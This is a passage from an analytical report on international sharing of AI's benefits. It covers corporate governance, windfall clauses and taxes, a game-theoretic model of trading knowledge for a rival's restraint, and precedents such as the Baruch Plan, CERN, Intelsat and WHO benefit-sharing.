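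The trust is the main check on the co-founders. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic therefore offers wide ownership and has unusual internal governance, but it separates the right to profit from the right to decide. This may benefit safety. Investors often want quick returns, and Bostrom notes how hard it would be to explain to Wall Street analysts that a company had given up billions of dollars for an ethical reason. Managers who don't need shareholders' votes can more easily delay a profitable model, but they can also more easily release one that most shareholders consider reckless.

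Foreign governments would struggle to gain influence by buying shares even if Anthropic gave all its shares equal votes. The American committee that reviews foreign investment can block large purchases or restrict the buyer's voting rights. A host government can also control a great deal without owning any shares, as shown by the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

### Taxes and public wealth funds

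O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate than a private clause and easier to enforce, because voters can remove a government that wastes the money and a government can compel a company to pay. But a tax needs a political majority, while a clause needs only a few companies to agree. Waiting for a tax is also risky, because a company that had already earned a windfall could use it to lobby against the tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) also raises the concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories capture enormous profits.

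AI companies have begun to propose taxes on themselves. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan that starts with better data on job losses and incentives to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support for a large part of the workforce. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. The essay also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments, so that they would own part of the growing economy as well as receiving benefits from it.

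The choice of tax matters because AI companies can become valuable long before they become profitable. A tax on profits would raise little from a company with an operating loss. A capital gains tax falls on the rise in an investment's value, so it could raise money from Anthropic's early investors even if the company never made a profit. But governments usually charge it only when investors sell, and many may wait years to do so.

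A public wealth fund could collect more by owning shares. Norway invests its oil revenue in a fund for present and future citizens, which held over $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. A government without such revenue would need another source of money to buy shares in AI companies. A tenth of Anthropic alone would have cost about $140 billion at the offer price.

O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss a more ambitious design, the Sovereign Automation Fund. It would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to its members and give each member a vote on how to use the pooled shares. Everyone in the world could be a member, and members could not sell their votes. This would spread control as well as money, but many companies have defences against any buyer who acquires more than 10% or 15% of their shares. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes it impossible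 to buy meaningful control, and Anthropic's structure now does too. A government could take the shares by law instead, but American courts might require it to compensate the owners.

None of these public schemes would automatically help people abroad. Amodei writes mainly about American policy, which would leave out the call-centre worker in Manila. The Philippines could tax the AI services that its own companies buy, but that would make AI more expensive there. As Bostrom notes, countries can also tax their residents' dividends and gains from foreign shares, but this raises far more for Norway than for Malawi.

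Foreign aid could send some of the revenue abroad. Bostrom points out that if AI made the host countries extremely rich, aid worth a fraction of 1% of their output could support everyone else. He is reluctant to rely on this, partly because nobody knows how states and donors would behave after such a large change. Governments already tend to spend money at home even when foreign projects would do more good per dollar.

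The Windfall Clause has the best international reach in theory, because its distributor could spend the money anywhere from the start. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax replace it, but did not think such a tax was politically feasible. For now, then, people outside the taxing countries depend mostly on gifts, such as the Public Benefit Fund and the co-founders' pledges.

### What money cannot replace

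Money can make up for lost wages and some risks, but it can buy access to AI only if someone is willing and able to sell. A Norwegian pension fund could own Anthropic shares and profit from them even while an American export order kept Norwegian hospitals from using the company's newest model. Bostrom expects the host government to consider such limits as AI becomes more useful in war.

A grant can pay for an engineering school, but the first graduates will arrive years later, when the technology may be very different. The form of the payment also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a basic income alone would not pay for enough public goods, such as a power grid that serves a whole district. They also cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, including malaria prevention, did more good per dollar than cash grants.

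A payment also does not give its recipient a say. O'Keefe and colleagues state that their clause would share the profits of advanced AI but leave control in private hands. They recommend that any shares a company donates carry no votes, partly to avoid legal problems. Anthropic's fund holds non-voting shares, so even if it gave every dollar to people in the poorest countries, it could not vote on their behalf against releasing a dangerous model.

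## When would a leader share in return for a rival's restraint?

A company that promises to give away a windfall gets little back except goodwill. A country may have a more selfish reason to share AI if a rival agrees to stop racing in return. The nuclear powers made a similar deal in the 1960s, when they offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build bombs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when such a deal could hold for AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and no journal version seems to exist.

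### The rules of the game

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. The gap, G, is the number of units by which the leader is ahead. Time is divided into periods, each of which runs as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and produces one new unit of knowledge with probability ν (nu).
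2. Research may also cause a failure, with probability φ (phi). A failure could be an accident, or a new tool that criminals steal. It costs both states λ (lambda), whichever of them caused it.
3. Each discovery at the frontier has a probability θ (theta) of being the decisive one, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. The race then ends. The winner gains τ (tau) in every later period and the loser pays κ (kappa).
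4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to give to the other.

Ordinary knowledge also has value, with each unit worth α (alpha) per period. If both states have a unit, they split its value equally, and if only the leader has it, the leader keeps all of the value. Sharing one unit therefore transfers α/2 per period from the leader to the laggard. Both states care less about the future than the present, so a payoff one period away is worth only δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff now.

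Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, so the gap never changes. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both states race. Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger.

Both sides suffer fewer accidents under this bargain. The leader is also certain to win the race, while the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. But the leader never shares the decisive discovery, so a laggard that accepts gives up any chance of winning.

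### An example in which only one gap works

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. They set λφ, the damage that one state's research is expected to do to each state per period, at 0.25. A leader that researches alone has a 4% chance (νθ = 0.4 × 0.1) of making the decisive discovery each period, so the bargain lasts 25 periods on average.

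Solving the game with these numbers gives the values below, in units of one period's research cost. These values exclude income that a state would receive whatever it chose. The leader's values apply just after an ordinary discovery, when the leader has to decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses | Outcome |
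|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader refuses |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has about a one-in-three chance of winning, so it prefers to keep racing. At a gap of 2 it prefers the deal, although it expects to end up worse off than if there were no race. At a gap of 3 the laggard wants the deal even more, but the leader now has so little to fear that it refuses to share its discovery, as it does at every larger gap. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

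The leader can gain from sharing because it would lose its exclusive knowledge anyway. A racing laggard would rediscover the same things by itself about as fast as the leader would hand them over under the bargain. By sharing, the leader avoids the laggard's accidents and the risk of defeat.

Surprisingly, high stakes make this bargain easier to reach. If defeat lowered a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at any gap because it would have too little to fear from defeat. The bargain also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is decisive, and ordinary AI that is moderately valuable. If ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered a share. If it is worth a great deal, both states gain so much from breaking the deal that the bargain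 fails at every gap.

At a gap of 2, the leader only narrowly prefers sharing, by 26.8 to 26.0, and the bargain would fail at every gap if the penalty for losing were 2.5 per period. Negotiators over real AI could not estimate these quantities that precisely. The example proves that a self-enforcing bargain is possible, but it gives no practical way to tell whether two particular states could make one.

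### Why pay in knowledge instead of cash?

If the leader offers the laggard one large payment to stop, the laggard can take the money and keep racing, because no world government exists to enforce the contract.

Regular payments have a different problem. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, and the leader then has no reason to continue them. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before the last payment, while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this will stop paying a step earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the two never make a deal.

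Sharing knowledge avoids the collapse because each transfer restores the gap to its original size. The laggard stays close enough to threaten a race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is far off. When discoveries are rare, cash can work too, because the laggard can expect many payments before they stop. Cash sometimes works even where sharing knowledge does not.

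Stafford and Trager mention restricted access to a model but do not analyse it. It would probably work more like cash. A hospital that uses a foreign model through an API does not learn how to build one, so its country falls further behind as the leader advances. Because the recipient does not learn to build a model, restricted access is safer than handing over methods or weights, but it also gives the recipient less power to hold the leader to its promise.

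Either state might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager test what happens if the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. The laggard can then take the knowledge the leader shares while still trying to overtake it, though it can't openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal its research. The bargain sometimes holds anyway, especially if the decisive discovery is many periods away or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research then isn't worth the risk.

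They also consider a laggard that cannot see the leader's discoveries. In that case, the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can work, but a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The deal can therefore collapse even if both states keep their word.

These results are more hopeful than those of the earlier race models in which knowing a rival's position could encourage both sides to cut corners. Those models covered a single contest, so nobody could punish a broken promise later.

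### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players. If a third state were also racing, the leader could not secure victory by offering the laggard technology in return for stopping, and would have less reason to share. The game also treats private companies as part of their states. Stafford and Trager argue that this is reasonable if governments can control who gets a company's technology, but a government that can block an export may still be unable to make a company teach its methods to a foreign rival.

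The two states also need to agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A fixed date is easier to check, but it could force the leader to reveal something dangerous.

The players also cannot spend money on safety or choose to go slowly. A companion paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), adds a choice between using a risky technology now and waiting until engineers understand it better. If two states are very hostile, a capable laggard is tempted to gamble on an unsafe version, and the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up. If the states are less hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, the risk is lower if the laggard stays behind.

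The bargain keeps the laggard capable but always behind. Between hostile states, a laggard in that position takes the greatest risks. The bargain is safe while the laggard keeps its promise but could be very dangerous if it broke down.

Stafford and Trager also count only the gains and losses of the two players, and other countries would have no say in what the two decide. A bargain that slowed medical research might suit both players but harm everyone else. For the most dangerous technologies, even one state's research might be too much.

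### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The closest historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from reaching countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear states and the rest. Some had bargaining power, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade.

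The superpowers began revising their draft in 1967. In the final text, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Under Article III, inspections must not hold back a country's economic development. The nuclear states also promise to give up their own weapons eventually, but set no date.

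Historians disagree about whether this was a trade. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to help countries that renounced the bomb. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of civilian technology. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of nuclear assistance persuaded some states to join. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers would help only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements.

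About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, according to the estimate Stafford and Trager use, and nine have done so. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that far more countries could have them within a decade. But not all of the other 31 or so held back because of the treaty. Some, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection, and others may never have wanted a bomb.

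Civilian help may also have made weapons easier to build. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Part of the link could run the other way, since a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for training, but Fuhrmann's case studies of India and Pakistan suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

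*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring about nuclear power stations. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, began or inherited power reactors without pursuing weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

Miller offers two reasons. A country that buys reactors attracts inspectors and foreign spies, so it's more likely to be caught. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor while 31 had working nuclear energy programmes. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better without nuclear power stations. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to need a large reactor.

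Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including ones that only trained people. Miller counted power programmes, most of which need imported fuel for as long as they run. Knowledge makes a weapon easier to build, but a state that depends on a supplier has more to lose by building one.

For AI, this suggests that the bargain in Stafford and Trager's game carries a risk. A supplier can stop sending fuel but can't take back what engineers have learned, so its only leverage over them is the promise of more knowledge. The laggard's growing ability keeps the leader to its side of the deal, but it is also the danger Fuhrmann identified.

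The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. Its review conference ended in deadlock in May 2026, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a dispute over Iran. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original deal. In October, with the United States at war with Iran, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Tehran as undecided about staying in. In the game, a leader can respond to suspected cheating only by ending the deal and racing. A real leader can also bomb its rival, and a country that expects an attack whether or not it cooperates has little reason to hold back.

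### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would start the arrangement, and most other states could join by accepting three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
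- The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- They would work together to keep high-risk AI out of the hands of non-members, partly by controlling exports of chips.

Each commitment supports the others. Benefit sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop non-members from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership and therefore its access to the chips and models.

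O'Keefe would let recipients choose the form of the benefits. A country might prefer cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, a reserved share of computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe also wants these countries to help design the whole package, because many believe the IAEA's assistance fell short of what it promised.

The main danger is that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep what it had received. Weights and chips would be the worst things to lose this way. Restricted access would be among the safest things to share, but it would again leave the recipient dependent on the leader. O'Keefe acknowledges that benefits have to strengthen recipients yet be of little use to a state that defects, and leaves their design to others.

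Chips resemble enriched uranium in that a few suppliers can cut off everyone else. According to O'Keefe, more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value comes from the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe. But most uses of AI chips are harmless, so chip controls hurt far more ordinary businesses than uranium controls do. China's large stock of smuggled chips suggests that they are also easier to smuggle than O'Keefe's analogy implies.

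Members of Chips for Peace would have unequal bargaining power. In Stafford and Trager's game, a state gets a share of the benefits because it could otherwise win the race. Few members could do that, but the Netherlands and Taiwan could demand a large share because nobody can make leading chips without them. Malawi has neither a frontier laboratory nor a chip factory, so its share would depend on how much the leaders valued wide membership. The bargain alone is therefore a poor guarantee that benefits reach the people who most need them.

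Governments could also make narrower deals. An American government might offer an ally protected access to a frontier model if the ally tightened its export controls, or offer a rival better defences against biological attack if it stopped a risky project. This is strategic benefit sharing, in which the giver offers benefits in return for a specific concession.

A rival would probably want more than a share of the benefits in return for a large concession. If China gave up its most advanced AI programme in return for access to American models, the United States could later cut off the access and keep its lead. China might therefore insist on a share of power, such as copies of the weights or a veto over the next training run. A leader can't easily take power back once it has shared it, which makes the offer more convincing but also makes the leader more reluctant to offer it.

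The two sides could build trust by moving in small steps that either can reverse. China might stop its largest training runs but keep its data centres intact, for example, so that it could start again if the United States broke its word. This threat to restart works much like the one in Stafford and Trager's game, and it too becomes worthless once one side has AI so powerful that it no longer fears a race.

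Sharing knowledge in return for restraint can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the worked example, a laggard two units behind gets a steady flow of knowledge, while one three units behind gets nothing. A government that expected such an offer might speed up its AI programme to have something to give up.

### Do the United States and China fit the game?

The stakes look high enough in late 2026, since the American and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The gap is much harder to judge. The best Chinese models trail the strongest American ones by months, so China may be too close to give up. The gap in hardware is far wider, and a leader that looked only at chips might see no need to share. The game includes only a single gap, in knowledge, so it doesn't cover a laggard that is close in one respect and far behind in another.

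The United States would also find it hard to trade knowledge for China's restraint when Chinese companies may already be getting that knowledge through distillation. An American offer would have to include something that distillation does not supply, such as training methods or chips, and either of these would help China more if it later decided to race.

There is also no single American leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another and own the knowledge that Washington would be offering. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed that the government can stop a company from serving foreigners. Forcing all three companies to give their methods to Chinese rivals would be a very different use of power. Even if the government did so, a Chinese promise of restraint would not end the race among the three.

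The NPT is a weak precedent for a deal between the two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union used it to restrain other countries while continuing their own arms race, and their arsenals of long-range warheads grew until the late 1980s. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, favours a similar system for autonomous weapons, with security guarantees for states that go without them. An American guarantee can reassure Japan, but no outside power could offer China a guarantee it would trust against the United States. The NPT is a better model for a deal that the United States and China might offer to all other countries.

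China and the US have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which scheduled the next talks for November. In the quoted passages, neither side offers to share technology or to limit what it builds. Just before the summit, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported mistrust and accusations of AI theft, but also a shared interest in warnings about incidents that threaten national security.

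The channel covers failures, which hurt both players in the game, and does not restrict the race. Two rivals can agree to it however large the gap between them, because a warning about a runaway cyberattack helps the country that receives it and does the sender little harm. If the agreement also included a promise of restraint, a state breaking that promise would have a strong reason not to report an accident, because accidents are one of the few things that can expose secret research.

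## What did earlier international projects manage to share?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world, once an international authority controlled every dangerous nuclear activity. Talks with its main rival, the Soviet Union, failed within months. Later projects were more successful at sharing particle accelerators and satellites. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) are still negotiating how to trade samples of dangerous viruses for vaccines.

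| Project | What members share | Who pays | Who votes | Time needed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nuclear fuel, plants and research under one owner | Nobody, because the owner never came into being | The UN Security Council, with or without a veto | No agreement (June to December 1946) |
| CERN | Accelerators and published results | Members, according to national income | One vote for each member | Almost five years (1949 to 1954) |
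| Intelsat | Satellite service, profits and inventions | Members, through investment and charges for use | Votes according to use | Two years (1962 to 1964), and four more to revise the terms (1969 to 1973) |
| WHO benefit sharing | Virus samples and data, in return for vaccines and money | Mostly manufacturers | One vote for each member, though negotiators seek consensus | Four years for influenza (2007 to 2011), unfinished for other diseases |

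### The Baruch Plan

The American offer began as a report to the State Department in March 1946. A group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the experts assumed that inspections alone could not keep governments from building bombs, so they proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would also do research, including on weapons, and supply countries with fuel for civilian power stations.

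The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some of them on its own soil, so joining would not leave a country defenceless. The plan for civilian fuel was weaker because the experts thought the authority could "denature" the fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is not technically possible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report, so he changed it. His version left mining and refining to private companies and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It also removed the veto on atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

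The veto lets any permanent member block Security Council decisions. Baruch wanted to stop a country that broke the agreement from vetoing its own punishment. Critics in Washington, including Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country started building bombs in secret, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics. They add that Baruch had told the American public so often how important the veto was that he had little room to compromise.

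The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its progress at the start, while the United States would keep making bombs until a late stage. The Americans could learn what they wanted and then walk out. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to play.

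The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so each government was asking the other to take an irreversible step first. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have disarmed before it had much reason to trust the new system.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions effectively blocked it.

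Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep American bombs to defend Europe, and they expected the monopoly to last for years. Any inspection system open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the US Air Force where to strike. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The United States kept its monopoly during the talks but lost it in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

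The Soviet Union received some American knowledge anyway, without giving anything in return. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication to justify the project's cost and define what scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves cut a passage about an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, and Soviet officials noticed the cut when they compared the editions. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied further information.

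The episode is still somewhat encouraging. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history, and its official policy, at least on paper, was to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think such radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But support for them can be shallow. Baruch and his advisers backed international control only as long as the United States would not have to compromise substantially. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

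### CERN

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, avoided the disputes that defeated the Baruch Plan because it excluded weapons from the start. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), says the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It also requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. According to CERN Courier, the founders wanted to restore the free exchange of knowledge after wartime secrecy.

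The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. According to CERN, the American physicist Isidor Rabi promoted the idea further at a UNESCO conference in June 1950, and 11 countries set up a provisional council in early 1952. Twelve states signed the convention in July 1953, as CERN's *Where did it all begin?* recounts, and it took effect in September 1954. The United States did not join. It was already building its own giant accelerator in New York, so CERN's founders never had to persuade the leading country to give anything up.

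CERN's members lose little by publishing their results openly. Knowing the mass of a new particle does not directly help a company sell a product or an army win a battle. A rival physicist who reads the paper still needs an accelerator to do the next experiment, and CERN's stays in Geneva. The convention also lets a member state withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

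CERN's results usually have little commercial value, but the World Wide Web is an exception. It began at CERN, which released the software to everyone for free in 1993. American companies such as Google and Amazon later made fortunes from services built on it. Some of CERN's European members might have objected to giving the web away if they had foreseen this.

CERN's members pay according to their national income. CERN lists 25 members for 2026, with total contributions of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%. Associate members such as India, Brazil and Pakistan pay smaller sums, which are not included in this total. The members' combined contributions for the year are well below the roughly $3 billion cost of the hardware for xAI's Grok 3 cluster.

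Each CERN member has one vote however much it pays, and the budget needs two-thirds of the votes. In theory, the 17 members that pay least could pass a budget against the wishes of the other eight, which provide 77% of the money. Large contributors have some protection under the convention, because members can choose which programmes to join beyond a basic minimum and pay only for those. The Council can also limit the share of a programme's cost that any one member pays. But large contributors probably accept equal votes mainly because the decisions concern physics experiments and do not threaten their security.

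This form of sharing reaches many scientists. The physicist John Ellis writes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the projects. It is also slow. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main accelerator, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. The ban on military work has not kept politics out entirely. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

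### Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for AI because one country was far ahead in a valuable technology and chose to share it. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, and no ally had seriously pressed it to share. But the United States was losing the space race, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory that would also impress poorer countries.

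The likely alternative was a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, which would have served mainly the busy routes between America and Europe. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, or about $2 billion in today's money.

The American government kept the first negotiations small. It left out the United Nations and the developing countries, partly because it expected them to demand one vote for each country. The Soviet Union might also have used UN talks to delay the project. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

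The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the project's inventions and technical information. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the satellites, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This estimate gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

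The Americans could block any decision, but they could not make the most important ones alone. For 14 kinds of decision, they needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If a dispute about the budget, contracts, launches or satellites lasted more than 60 days, they needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

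The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States had to promise to renegotiate later. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up their own regional networks.

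By then the United States had achieved most of what it wanted. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small. Early control had also let the Americans choose geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth, over AT&T's design, which needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations.

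Poorer countries gained from that choice because cheaper ground stations made it easier for them to connect. They also gained from a rule that barred Intelsat from charging some countries more than others. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher.

Competition eventually ended the arrangement. Intelsat faced domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Poorer countries' access had depended on a subsidy that suited the United States during the Cold War. When the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to court those countries, and they could not preserve the subsidy without its support. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because rich countries no longer supported the old model.

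Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multilateral project in a commercially and strategically important technology. The claim is fair, but Intelsat's timing was also unusually lucky. A leader that expects to lose its advantage has good reason to give up future votes in exchange for control today. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to make that trade if its lead in AI grows.

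### Vaccines in return for virus samples

Richer countries need poorer ones to share samples of new viruses through the WHO. Vaccine makers use these samples, and outbreaks often begin in countries that cannot afford the resulting vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu to the WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine. Four years of negotiations led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

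Under the framework, countries share influenza samples through a network of laboratories, and manufacturers that want them sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving that much for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also contribute towards half of its running costs, initially about $28 million a year. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether companies would honour these contracts, or whether the governments that host their factories would let them, when those countries' own populations wanted the vaccine.

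The framework did not cover COVID-19, because a coronavirus caused it. The WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

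None of this has taken effect. The agreement cannot operate without an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which is meant to set out the details. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025. They missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the members gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported after a further round of talks in November that they still aimed to finish by May 2027.

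The main dispute is over when a user's obligations begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals that negotiators discussed in July. African countries want to keep control of their samples and raw data, grant access through national or regional institutions, and place binding obligations on users from an early stage. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different terms for different users. Both proposals include binding contracts and a tracking code for each sample. But the EU and other rich countries argue that strict terms for every researcher would slow science and burden small companies, and might drive users to get data elsewhere.

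James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International thinks control over samples gives poorer countries little bargaining power. Love (2026) points out in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a manufacturer can often get the same virus from another country, and that it may be impossible to prove which sample or genetic sequence led to a product. Love would impose the obligations later, when a company asks governments for permission to sell its vaccine. Pakistan's negotiator, quoted by Cullinan, replied that finding data somewhere is different from having timely and lawful access to it under an agreed system.

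Love has the stronger argument about bargaining power. A government can refuse to license a product much more easily than it can trace a sequence that thousands of laboratories have copied. But the proposal gives the most leverage to countries with large markets, which can often afford vaccines already.

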